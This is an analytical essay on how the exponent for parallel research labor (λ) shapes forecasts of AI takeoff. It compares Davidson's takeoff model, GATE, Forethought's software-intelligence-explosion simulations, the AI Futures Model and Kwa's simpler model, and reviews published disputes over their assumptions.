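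The ranking depends on how wide a range Davidson gave each parameter, so a more uncertain parameter can outrank one that has more effect per unit of change. Epoch AI calls the analysis "superficial". In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report objects that changing one parameter while keeping the rest at their defaults can be misleading, and asks for its average effect over many values of the others. This matters for λ because its effect depends on the rest of the model. λ makes little difference if the gap is small, since developers can cross much of it by buying more chips, but it matters more if the gap is large and they have to rely more on research.

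Takeoff took 0.8 years at the 10th percentile of the random runs and 12.5 years at the 90th, a gap much larger than any change that λ is known to cause. For comparison, when Davidson reran the model with a distribution of training requirements whose median was 100,000 times lower, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7 and the 90th percentile fell to 6.1.

These figures may understate the effect of a low λ. They include only runs in which AI could automate all cognitive tasks by 2100, which excludes at least a tenth of the runs. Runs with a low λ were presumably more likely to be excluded, and their takeoffs would have been among the longest.

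Kannegieter reports that lowering λ alone from 0.7 to 0.1, with other parameters at their best-guess settings, delays full automation from 2040 to 2045. Takeoff starts when AI can automate 20% of tasks, and a low λ slows research before that point as well as after it, so some of the delay may come before takeoff. Takeoff can therefore lengthen by at most five years, as long as the lower λ doesn't bring the 20% milestone forward.

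Five years is a large shift for this model. Davidson estimates that AI systems short of full automation bring the date forward by about six years, by helping with research and enlarging the economy. But a λ of 0.1 is far from what most modellers use. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 3/4, and *GATE* uses 0.4. Going only from 0.7 to 0.3 should delay full automation by less than five years, and probably by much less, because most of the slowdown comes below 0.3. In the table above, software's doubling time rises from 3.2 years to 7.4 at λ = 0.3 and 22 at λ = 0.1. Raising the returns parameter to fit past progress would shrink the delay further.

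The commenter who doubted Kannegieter's argument about hype reran the model and found that the same change in λ had a smaller effect, adding three years at his own preferred settings and two at the aggressive ones. Kannegieter agreed to specify that his five-year delay applied to the best-guess settings, and noted that the conservative settings gave a longer one.

Davidson explained that the aggressive settings reach full automation much sooner, in 2027 instead of 2040, so slower research has less time to cause a delay. A smaller gap also requires less research to cross. He calculates that even without help from AI, developers could cross a 100-fold gap in two or three years. One of the two factors of ten would come from devoting a larger share of the world's chips to the largest training run.

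In relative terms, however, lowering λ lengthens the wait from 2023 to full automation by 29% at the best-guess settings (from 17 years to 22) and by 50% at the aggressive settings (from four years to six). The dates are too rounded for a precise comparison, but they don't suggest that λ matters proportionally less in a fast scenario.

These dates are all forecasts from 2023, and even then they varied between versions of the model. Davidson's summary puts the median date of full automation at 2043, while *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years. The assumption about software is the most clearly outdated. Davidson chose a doubling time of 2.5 years, deliberately slower than the one to two years that most measurements showed, and said that a more aggressive choice would bring full automation two to five years closer. Two years later, Forethought estimated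 a doubling time of about six months. The direction and rough size of λ's effect are therefore more useful today than the dates.

### The exponent in GATE

Epoch AI's 2025 *GATE* model also covers automation, investment and research, and it keeps the exponent λ on research input. At its λ of 0.4, 1,000 times as much research input makes software progress 16 times as fast, compared with 126 times at Davidson's 0.7. Because *GATE* holds r fixed, its low λ doesn't contradict past progress, but the speedup is still smaller.

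Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, spent about three hours reviewing a draft of the *GATE* paper. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he says GATE represents how AI earns money, and how investors turn that money into chip factories, better than Davidson's model does. He objects to what GATE counts as research input, not to the exponent. He could not tell how it handled declining returns to software research as software nears its limits, or AI systems that become better researchers when trained with more compute. As far as he could tell, its assumptions in effect left out AI that is faster or more capable than people, which he considered a fatal flaw.

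The lower λ is, the more it matters whether a model treats faster AI researchers as equivalent to more researchers. If a model treats a tenfold increase in speed as a tenfold increase in number, a λ of 0.4 reduces the tenfold gain to a factor of 2.5, compared with 5 at Davidson's value.

Greenblatt also found that the 95th-percentile scenario on *GATE*'s website was much less aggressive than his own median expectation for takeoff. He couldn't identify which parameters caused the difference. The low exponent may be one of them, since it limits how much a sudden increase in AI labor can speed up research. But adjusting it would not add the faster and more capable AI systems that he thought were missing.

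## Simulations of a software intelligence explosion with fixed compute

Davidson's 2023 model lets compute grow throughout takeoff, but two 2025 Forethought papers hold it fixed once AI does all AI research. Eth and Davidson ask whether software progress would then accelerate, an outcome they call a software intelligence explosion. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates how fast progress would become and how far it would go.

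### Whether progress would accelerate

Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. The best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. These figures cover only training efficiency. Eth and Davidson raise their estimate to between 1 and 4, because software research also produces new capabilities and improvements that developers add after the main training run. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more compute for experiments every year. Since that range includes 1, they conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" but far from certain.

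λ doesn't enter that estimate, but it does affect how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. A note to the Forethought report's growth graph says that the graph ignores this effect. In other words, the graph assumes λ = 1. If the first doubling of software takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and software improves about 30-fold in ten months. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, and the first ten take 80 days.

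With λ included, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. At λ = 0.3 and r = 0.7, each doubling would take 9% longer than the last, and software would improve about 170-fold in ten months. If r were 3 instead, each doubling would be 13% shorter than the last, and the first ten would take 174 days.

### How the simulation works

Davidson and Houlden run a short program thousands of times over with randomly drawn inputs. Each step of the program is one doubling of software. The program adds the current doubling time to the clock, and then updates two numbers:

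next doubling time = current doubling time · 2^(p(1/r − 1))

next r = current r − (starting r / number of doublings to the limit)

The first line is the relationship from the previous paragraph, with p in place of λ. The second line makes r fall steadily until it reaches zero when software is as good as it can get. Progress that starts out accelerating will therefore eventually slow down, usually long before software reaches that limit.

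The initial speed-up, one of the program's four inputs, sets the first doubling time. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so a speed-up of 8 makes the first doubling take 11 days. The three-month doubling time is shorter than the six months Eth and Davidson use because it counts gains in ability as well as efficiency. An improvement counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as doubling the number of AI copies would.

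The starting value of r has a median of 1.2 and ranges from 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and Houlden reach the median by adjusting Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They double it to account for better capabilities, then raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after training. They lower it to 3 because experiment compute is fixed, to 1.7 because researchers used to find easy improvements each time hardware reached a new scale, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen before AI takes over research.

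They assume that software can improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates before it reaches its limits. They guess that the first fully automated researchers will need between 100 and a million times as much training computation as a human lifetime of learning. Beyond closing that gap, they allow for a further 10,000-fold to 10-billion-fold improvement from sources such as better data and learning methods that a brain can't use. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so they count each factor of ten as about one year of progress.

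The fourth input, p, is the one that contains λ.

### The range for parallel labor

p answers a simple question: if the amount of parallel research labor doubled overnight, how many times would the pace of software progress double? Davidson and Houlden calculate it as λ times α, where α is the share of software progress that comes from labor and not from experiment compute. They set λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5, which gives a p of 0.3. Doubling the number of AI researchers then speeds up progress by 23%.

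The simulations draw p from a log-uniform distribution between 0.15 and 0.6. If α is 0.5, this range corresponds to a λ between 0.3 and 1.2. But a p at the top of the range doesn't require a λ above 1, because α could be larger.

Davidson and Houlden give little support for these numbers. They explain why λ should be below 1 with the saying that nine women can't make a baby in a month. In a footnote, they say they aren't aware of good evidence about its value and refer readers to the notes on the Full Takeoff Model's playground. They also label this input "less important" than the others.

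Davidson and Houlden draw p independently of r. They argue that the best evidence is about r, so a higher p should go with a higher β, leaving r unchanged. This is their reply to the possible objection that λ, α and β are the fundamental quantities and that p and r both depend on them.

The simulations also draw the initial speed-up from its own distribution, between 2 and 32 with a median of 8. This choice matters more, because a low λ can't reduce the initial speed-up in any run. λ only affects how much later software improvements add to the pace. In the simple fully automated model, most of λ's effect on takeoff came through the initial speed-up, so these simulations leave out that part of its effect.

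### How λ could affect the initial speed-up

Davidson and Houlden use λ in one of their methods for estimating the initial speed-up. They define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, so total labor rises 900-fold. The higher thinking speed multiplies the pace of progress by 30^α, or 5.5, and the larger number of researchers multiplies it by 30^(λα), or 2.8, for a combined speed-up of about 15.

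The same calculation would give a speed-up of 9 at λ = 0.3, 13 at λ = 0.5, 18 at λ = 0.7 and 30 at λ = 1. Even at λ = 0, where the extra copies would add nothing, the speed-up would be 5.5.

Their other methods mostly rely on AI researchers' judgment. Five researchers were asked directly how much such systems would speed up AI progress, and their answers imply a speed-up of about 10 for software. When the same researchers estimated each source of the gain separately, the result was 28. An estimate based on how much researchers would slow down with less compute gave 21. Anyone answering these questions has to allow for the difficulty of using so many researchers at once, but the answers don't show how much they allowed for it.

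The chosen median of 8 is lower than all of these. Davidson and Houlden say they are being conservative, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements by then. With α at 0.5, their formula gives 8 only if λ is about 0.22, well below the 0.6 they use for p. The two values are compatible because the formula ignores those earlier improvements, but the gap shows that the initial speed-up doesn't reflect any particular view of λ.

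### Results

The table gives the share of runs in which software alone produces a given amount of progress within a given time.

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round these to about 60% and 20% for one year, and advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. A year of progress here means a year of AI progress from compute and software combined. They attribute half of recent progress to each, so three years of total progress requires six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings.

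Davidson and Houlden also try two variants. One accounts for the time it takes to train new systems by using some of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs, which changes the results by no more than two percentage points. In the other, AI's contribution builds up over five years before full automation, and the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. They think the chance rises because this variant starts earlier, with a higher r and more room for improvement, so it isn't a clean test of gradual automation.

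### Changing λ in the simulation

Davidson and Houlden plot how the results change with each of the other three inputs, but not with p. The next table shows the effect of p, calculated here from their two update rules. The calculation keeps α at 0.5 and the other inputs at their medians: an initial speed-up of 8, a starting r of 1.2, and limits 11 years away.

| λ | p | Fastest pace, relative to recent software progress | Time for 3 years of progress | Progress in the first year |
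|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 9.2 times | 8.1 months | 4.3 years |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 10.2 times | 7.6 months | 4.4 years |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 11.2 times | 7.1 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 12.9 times | 6.4 months | 4.5 years |

λ makes almost no difference to the first year's progress. r starts only slightly above 1 and drops below it after 15 doublings, so progress speeds up a little and then slows down. A higher λ strengthens both effects, and they largely cancel out. At every λ in the table, progress is back to its starting pace after about 29 doublings.

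The other inputs matter much more than p. With p at 0.3, the first year brings between 1 and 11 years of progress across the range of r, between 1.1 and 6.7 across the range of the initial speed-up, and between 3.4 and 5.2 across the range of the distance to the limits. These results support Davidson and Houlden's claim that p is less important.

These calculations count a year of AI progress as eight doublings, four from software and four from compute. In a footnote, Davidson and Houlden mention four doublings a year when converting the distance to the limits. That would put the limits at most 64 doublings away, fewer than the 80 needed for ten years of progress, so the published 18% would be impossible. If the limits were only 44 doublings away, the first year would bring 3.5 years of progress at λ = 0.3 and 3.1 at λ = 1. The effect of λ would still be small, but it would reverse direction.

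λ matters more when r is far from 1. At the top of the range for r, three years of progress takes 4.4 months at λ = 0.3 and 1.7 months at λ = 1. Whether that much progress fits into four months can therefore depend on λ. At the bottom of the range, progress slows from the start, and a lower λ makes it slow less. The first year then brings 1.4 years of progress at λ = 0.3 but only 0.7 at λ = 1.

The results differ greatly if λ also affects the initial speed-up. In the following table, the speed-up is 8 at λ = 0.6 and varies in proportion to 30^(λα), the term for the number of researchers in Davidson and Houlden's formula. All other inputs stay at their medians.

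| λ | Initial speed-up | Time for 3 years of progress | Progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 13.5 months | 2.7 years |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 9.0 months | 3.9 years |
| 0.7 | 9.5 | 6.0 months | 4.9 years |
| 1 | 15.8 | 3.3 months | 5.5 years |

Three years of progress now takes about four times as long at λ = 0.3 as at λ = 1, compared with 1.3 times as long before. The gap would be wider if automation added more copies and less speed. Replacing each person with 900 AI systems at human speed would provide the same labor, but λ would then apply to a 900-fold increase in the number of workers, instead of a 30-fold increase, in determining the initial speed-up.

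Linking λ to the initial speed-up would probably also spread out the simulated results. A run with a low λ is currently as likely as any other to start with a 32-fold speed-up. If a low λ usually came with a small speed-up and a high λ with a large one, there would be more very slow runs and more very fast ones. How many more depends on how much of the uncertainty about the speed-up comes from λ, which Davidson and Houlden don't estimate.

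### Greenblatt's use of 0.7

Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed *GATE*, used λ to estimate whether progress would accelerate. In an online discussion, he tried to infer the returns to research labor from recent progress in language models. He thought that each year the number of people working on them had roughly tripled, but average researcher quality had fallen, so the quality-adjusted workforce had only doubled.

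He then used a λ of 0.7, from Davidson's 2023 model. Since 2^0.7 is 1.6, doubling the workforce was as good as having the same people work 1.6 times as fast. With a λ of 0.4 this multiplier would have been 1.3, and with a λ of 1 it would have been 2.

Greenblatt then separated the contribution of labor from that of compute, which had grown about fourfold a year. He guessed, partly from polls, that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times more slowly. This gives compute a weight of 0.4, because 10^0.4 is about 2.5, and leaves 0.6 for labor. Algorithms had become three to four times as efficient each year.

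Greenblatt combined these numbers incorrectly, and he accepted another participant's correction. After the correction, the growth rate of research input is 0.4 · ln 4 + 0.6 · ln 1.6, or 0.84. Efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, a growth rate of ln 3.5, or 1.25, which is 1.5 times as large. With compute fixed, only labor's 0.6 share counts, which lowers the ratio from 1.5 to 0.9, just below the threshold of 1.

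The table shows how it changes for other values of λ. In the second column of ratios, λ also applies to the AI systems that replace the human researchers.

| λ | Yearly gain from doubling the workforce | Ratio with λ applied to people only | Ratio with λ applied to people and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 1.04 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 2 times | 0.77 | 0.97 |

If λ applies only to people, a lower value makes acceleration more likely, because past hiring would have added less effective labor and each unit of that labor must have produced more progress. When λ is 0.4, the ratio crosses the threshold for acceleration.

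But a lower λ should also reduce what developers gain from running more AI systems. Greenblatt assumed that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a given AI system costs 2.4 times less to run and also works somewhat faster. At λ = 0.7, this happens to exactly double effective labor. Labor rises only 1.7-fold at λ = 0.4, and 2.4-fold at λ = 1. When λ applies to both people and AI, a lower value makes acceleration less likely. λ would cancel out if labor were the only input, but much of the past progress came from compute, which λ doesn't reduce in this calculation.

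Davidson thought Greenblatt had left out a more important effect, which is that more efficient training also makes AI systems smarter. Davidson estimated that doubling efficiency was worth about two doublings of labor. That raises the ratio from 0.9 to 1.8, a bigger change than any in the table. Greenblatt agreed that his estimate had been too low and raised his probability that progress would accelerate, from 50% to about 60%.

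The two also disagreed about λ. Davidson said his median was now closer to 0.4, though he acknowledged there was little evidence. Greenblatt found this implausible because it would mean that 1,000 average researchers achieve only as much as one average researcher working 16 times as fast. He was more willing to believe that 1,000 researchers are worth 100 working 2.5 times as fast, which also follows from a λ of 0.4. He settled on about 0.55 for changes of the size that mattered to his estimate.

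### The dispute over false precision

One reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper objected that it was far more elaborate than its evidence could support. The paper runs to 40 pages and includes a growth model from economics and thousands of random simulations, but many of the inputs are guesses. The reader's main example was the distance to the limits of software. Davidson and Houlden suggest, for instance, that fundamental improvements to the brain's way of learning could make it 3 to 30 times as efficient, and the reader asked why the figure couldn't be 300 or three million. The reader also saw no justification for the estimate of diminishing returns to parallel labor, and worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

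Davidson replied that the model is only four lines long, and that the paper is long because it looks at each input from several angles. He conceded that the estimate of the limits was especially speculative and that the simulations probably understated the uncertainty about it. But he argued that the paper still contained evidence about the size of an explosion, such as reasons to think that r may already be below 1, in which case an explosion wouldn't last long. He also added warnings to the paper and removed the word "exactly" from its description of what it would estimate.

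Another reader said that a calculation is only as accurate as its least accurate input, so an informal guess might be better. Davidson answered that the simulation makes the reasoning easier to check and lets others substitute their own numbers.

The criticism is fair about λ, since Davidson and Houlden say they have no good evidence for it. But a better estimate of p would barely change their results, because the other inputs matter much more. Davidson makes a good point about substituting other numbers, which the paper's online tool lets readers do. However, someone who thinks AI researchers would get in each other's way would have to lower both p and the initial speed-up, because the model doesn't connect the two and lowering p alone changes little.

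## Faster researchers, more researchers, and the AI Futures Model

Davidson and Houlden's formula for the initial speed-up applies λ to the number of AI researchers but not to their thinking speed. Speed counts in full because a team that works 50 times as fast can still learn from each result before planning the next experiment, but a team with 50 times as many members counts as only 50^λ times the original team because it has to start much of its work before the rest is finished. Automation would probably raise both speed and numbers, so a modeller has to decide how much of the gain to assign to each.

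### Fifty times the speed and fifty times the copies

Suppose AI systems replace a research staff with 50 times as many researchers, each working 50 times as fast. The factor by which research labor rises, shown in the table, depends on whether the modeller counts the speedup in full or treats it as another 50-fold increase in headcount.

| λ | 50 times the headcount, no change in speed | Both gains, speed counted in full | Both gains, speed entered as headcount |
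|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 162 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 239 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 354 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 773 | 239 |
| 1 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

At λ = 0.4, counting the 50-fold speedup in full gives 50 · 50^0.4, or about 239. Treating the speedup as extra headcount gives 2,500^0.4, or about 23, which is too low by a factor of about ten.

This mistake is easy to miss because 2,500^0.7 is also 239, so someone who enters everything as headcount at λ = 0.7 gets the same answer as someone who counts speed in full at λ = 0.4. The answers would differ with another mix of speed and headcount. If developers ran 2,500 times as many researchers at human speed, labor would rise 239-fold at λ = 0.7 but only 23-fold at λ = 0.4.

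Greenblatt used the distinction to answer a commenter who expected parallel work to hold automated research back. The commenter suggested that 1,000 AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that integrating their work might get disproportionately harder as groups were added. Greenblatt agreed that the losses could be large, but noted that the AI researchers would also be 50 times faster. With an exponent of 0.4, about the harshest he had heard of, having 50 times as many workers would still be equivalent to a fivefold gain in speed. On these numbers, most of the added labor comes from speed, so even a very low λ preserves most of it.

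### Three imaginary companies

More labor doesn't speed up progress proportionally, because fast researchers still have to wait for their experiments. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 post, uses three imaginary companies to estimate what such a workforce could achieve without more compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
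| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Median of a leading AI company | Mixed, as after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips (Nvidia's AI chips) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

Each company gets 10 million chip-years of compute. AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Chips wouldn't run any faster during that year, so readers have to ignore the very long training runs that 50 years would allow. AutomatedCorp could do a five-year run on 50,000 chips only if the same run would also work on 2.5 million chips in a tenth of a year.

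SlowCorp, the slowest company in the argument, has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time, a fifth of its staff and none of its best people. The post's estimate is that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If losing that much speed, staff and talent makes research at least ten times slower, gaining a similar amount should make it at least ten times faster. The central estimate for AutomatedCorp is a speedup of about 20 times. Anyone who expects a much smaller speedup from automation has to explain why losing labor would slow research so much more than gaining it would speed research up.

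One possible explanation is that the losses from parallel work increase with the size of the workforce. Staff rises fivefold from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and 50-fold from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. If λ is 0.7 for the first increase and 0.3 for the second, the extra people multiply labor by about the same amount in each case (3.1 and 3.2).

A simple formula shows how much the central estimate depends on λ. At λ = 0.3, the gains in speed and headcount raise AutomatedCorp's labor 162-fold. If this makes progress 20 times as fast, and none of that comes from the researchers' greater ability, each 1% increase in labor speeds up progress by about 0.59%. The gain in speed would then make progress about ten times as fast even if the additional 196,000 researchers contributed nothing. At λ = 1, the two gains together would make it about 100 times as fast. The argument for a tenfold speed-up therefore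 holds even if λ is very low, but it doesn't help to establish the value of λ.

The two jumps might also differ for other reasons. A week may be worth less than a fiftieth of a year, because people lose time getting started and switching between tasks. SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp gains many more like the few top researchers NormalCorp already has. If a handful of exceptional researchers matter most, losing them would hurt more than adding others like them would help.

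A commenter raised what seems a stronger objection. AI companies have adapted their methods to the labor and compute they have. If one of them suddenly had a week and 500 million chips, it would flounder, but a company that had always worked that way would have developed suitable methods and would do much better. Some of SlowCorp's imagined slowness comes from the sudden change, and AutomatedCorp would get no corresponding gain. So ten is too high an estimate of how much the missing labor slows SlowCorp, though it is hard to tell how far off it is.

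The post argues against this kind of objection that today's mix of labor and compute isn't special. AI research uses more than ten million times as much compute as it did in 2012, and progress has continued throughout. The post also describes aliens who work 50 times as slowly as people. If they ran the same thought experiment with a human company in place of AutomatedCorp and expected little from the extra speed, they would be wrong. But this is only a reason to treat the two jumps alike in the absence of better evidence. The estimate for the first jump is still an intuition, and the post assumes away one of the main worries about copies, that thousands of them might think too much alike.

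### Deep and shallow research

Another commenter thought such disagreements came from different guesses about how research is structured. Extra workers soon run out of things to do if each discovery depends on a long chain of earlier ones, but if many lines of work can proceed independently, they help a great deal and can often work around a slow step.

For example, suppose a project has 1,000 tasks that take one person a day each, arranged in stages, and no stage can start until the one before it is finished. With 20 stages of 50 tasks, a team of 50 finishes in 20 days, which is 50 times as fast as one person. With 200 stages of five tasks, only five people can work at once, so the same team takes 200 days. That is five times as fast as one person, which corresponds to a λ of 0.41. One person working 50 times as fast would finish either project in 20 days, because the number of stages limits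 how much adding people speeds up the project but not how much faster work does.

The commenter proposed building simple models of such dependencies. Greenblatt doubted they would add much to what one can learn from the economics literature and from how AI companies divide up their research today. Such a model would also need the number of stages as an input. Nobody has measured that number for AI research, so modelers would have to guess it instead of guessing λ.

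Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), took a similar approach in a simulation of research teams. The simulation limits parallel work with explicit rules instead of an exponent. Each team can run at most three experiments at once. If it has fewer than three and all of them are already running, it selects another. A team with research taste T looks at T randomly chosen experiments and picks the one with the best payoff for the serial time it needs.

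These rules limit the gains from faster researchers as well as from more researchers. If experiments take 30 days to run, a team with three slots can start a new one only every ten days on average, however fast its members think. Each extra team would add three slots. This reverses the usual treatment, which discounts extra researchers but not extra speed. Lifland notes that the cap should probably rise over time, but he kept it at three.

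In the simulation, the value of taste also depends on how much experiments differ in payoff. If payoffs follow an exponential distribution and all experiments take equally long, the best of ten is worth 2.9 times an average experiment, and the best of 100 is worth 5.2 times. If a few experiments were worth far more than the rest, choosing from more candidates would help much more.

### From coding labor to research progress

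The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. In the group's AI Futures Model, takeoff runs from an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff, to superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Along the way, AI also becomes as good as the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill called research taste. Unlike in Davidson and Houlden's simulations, a company's supply of chips can keep growing during takeoff.

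The model first calculates coding labor. It divides coding into many tasks, and AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. The model adds human and AI labor on each task, then combines the tasks so that labor on one is a poor substitute for labor on another. If AI could do 90% of the tasks in unlimited quantities, people would concentrate on the remaining 10%, and total coding labor would rise about 32-fold.

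λ comes in next. The model raises total coding labor to the power 0.5 to get what it calls serial coding labor, so a 32-fold increase counts as 5.7. The equations have no separate term for speed. AI that codes faster simply provides more labor, which then goes through the exponent.

This works only if speed has first been converted into an equivalent number of coders. At λ = 0.5, coders who work four times as fast are equivalent to 16 times as many coders at normal speed. The distinction matters when a modeller uses surveys of how much AI helps, such as the April 2026 one in which Anthropic's staff reported an average speedup of about four times. If that figure measures serial speed, it would equal a 16-fold increase in the number of coders, but if it measures the equivalent number of coders, it would equal only a twofold increase in speed.

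The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses. A λ of 0.5 is between the 0.4 in *GATE* and the 0.6 in Davidson and Houlden's simulations.

Experiments need chips as well as code, so the model then combines serial coding labor, W, with experiment compute to get experiment throughput:

throughput = (a · K^(−0.155) + (1 − a) · W^(−0.155))^(−1/0.155)

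Here K is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, which means that ten times as many chips count as about 4.5 times as many. The share parameter a sets how much weight compute gets relative to labor. The substitution parameter of −0.155 makes it slightly harder to replace one input with the other than if labor and compute each had a fixed percentage effect. Finally, the model multiplies throughput by research taste, T, to get research effort:

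growth rate of A = T · throughput · A^(−β)

Doubling research taste doubles research effort because no exponent is applied to taste. The gain from doubling coding labor is smaller, since the exponent λ reduces it and limited compute then reduces it further.

### How much λ changes experiment throughput

If coding labor became unlimited, the second term in the throughput formula would fall to zero. With K set to 1 today, throughput would then level off at a^(−1/0.155). The AI Futures Model gives a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 201 times for the research speedup from unlimited coding labor. The geometric midpoint is about 20, which corresponds to an a of 0.63.

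The next table uses that value and keeps experiment compute and taste constant. Each entry is the factor by which throughput rises.

| Coding labor multiplied by | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 13 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

When labor increases a thousandfold, the results at λ = 0.3 and λ = 1 differ by a factor of 3, compared with a factor of 126 when compute imposes no limit. But the results approach the cap slowly. Even a million times as much coding labor raises the result only to 13 at λ = 1, so λ still matters for any workforce that a company could plausibly run.

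How much λ matters depends on the cap. If the cap is 2, so that unlimited coding labor would only double the pace, a thousandfold increase produces a speed-up of 1.2 at λ = 0.3 and 1.6 at λ = 1. If the cap is 201, the speed-ups are 2.9 and 19. The authors' uncertainty about the cap therefore affects the result at least as much as any reasonable disagreement about λ.

Lifland thinks the model may set the limit too low, because it leaves out a company's ability to switch to research that needs less experiment compute once it has vast amounts of labor. This is one reason he expects a somewhat faster takeoff than the model predicts. He puts the chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under three years at 60%, compared with the model's 43%.

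### Kwa's simpler model

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, thought the AI Futures Model was too complex. It has 33 parameters, and changing just one of them could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes his alternative, which has eight parameters and uses this equation:

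growth rate of A = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · A^(−β)

L is human labor, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Kwa assumes that AI is never the bottleneck on the tasks it can do, so people concentrate on the rest. Human labor on each remaining task doubles if AI does half of the tasks and rises 100-fold if AI does 99%.

Kwa puts the labor exponent, α, at roughly 0.1 to 0.3. This exponent includes both the losses from parallel work and the limited contribution of labor relative to compute. The AI Futures Model's λ, at 0.5, covers only the losses from parallel work, so Kwa's lower number doesn't by itself imply that those losses are larger. In the AI Futures Model, with a at 0.63, a 1% increase in serial coding labor raises throughput by 0.37%. Multiplying 0.37 by a λ of 0.5 gives 0.19, in the middle of Kwa's range. The comparable number in Davidson and Houlden's simulations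 is p, which has a median of 0.3.

With an α between 0.1 and 0.3, automating 99% of research tasks speeds up research by a factor of only 1.6 to 4, before counting any growth in compute or the human workforce. Kwa estimates that AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026. By the same formula, research was then 3% to 23% faster than it would have been without AI.

Even so, in most of Kwa's simulations research output is between 300 and 3,000 times its starting level by 2035, largely because compute keeps growing. His median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032. The date depends mostly on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how quickly automation increases as AI improves. Labor's share of the combined labor and compute exponents, which Kwa varied from 0.12 to 0.35, makes little difference because both inputs grow quickly.

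This doesn't settle how much the exponent matters for takeoff. Kwa presents the model as a forecast of timelines because it leaves out the superhuman research taste that drives takeoff in the AI Futures Model. AI also never does all of the research in Kwa's model. Because outside growth in compute drives so much of the progress, a low labor exponent can slow progress less than it would with a fixed stock of chips.

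Kwa suggested that AI researchers might coordinate better than people, especially with help from humans who used to be coders, and so lose less from running both labor and experiments in parallel. He wasn't sure whether this would differ in practice from giving the AI researchers better taste. One of the AI Futures Model's authors agreed that the model should ideally use different exponents for humans and AI.

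Under the throughput formula, if AI coders had a λ of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a thousandfold increase in their labor would raise throughput 4.1-fold instead of 2.9-fold, about 40% more. Kwa also raised the possibility that superhuman researchers could learn as much from experiments that use less compute. That could matter more, because it would raise the cap.

### Research taste and the speed of takeoff

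By default, the AI Futures Model assigns the median human researcher a taste of 1 and the top one in a thousand a taste of 3.7. At first, AI replaces only the researchers it is better than, so average taste rises slowly. Once AI is better than nearly everyone, the average rises as fast as AI improves.

Doubling a company's taste would increase its research effort as much as multiplying its coding labor by eight at λ = 1, by about 63 at λ = 0.5, and by nearly 1,000 at λ = 0.3. A lower λ therefore makes takeoff depend more on taste.

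Taste can also keep rising after coding labor has stopped helping. In the model, taste grows exponentially with standard deviations of human research ability, so a system nine standard deviations above the human median would have a taste of about 50, well above the 20-fold limit on what coding labor can contribute. Kwa said he had no idea whether such a system would find research ideas 50 times better. The authors replied that the full model includes limits on taste, and cited a survey with 12 responses which suggested that the pattern is about right within the human range. This evidence is thin, and the model's treatment of taste is no better supported than other modellers' values of λ.

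The fastest takeoffs in the model usually involve what the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity, in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI capabilities faster than the last. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If compute and coding labor stay constant, T rises in proportion to A^m, and

growth rate of A is proportional to A^(m−β)

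Progress accelerates if m is greater than β. The simpler models have the same condition for a software intelligence explosion, but with λ in place of m. Better software accelerates research by helping each researcher choose better experiments, not by increasing the number of researchers.

λ could still affect the result through β. If a modeller infers β from past progress, a lower λ goes with a lower β, which here makes a taste-only singularity more likely. This is the opposite of what most people would expect from a harsher parallelization penalty.

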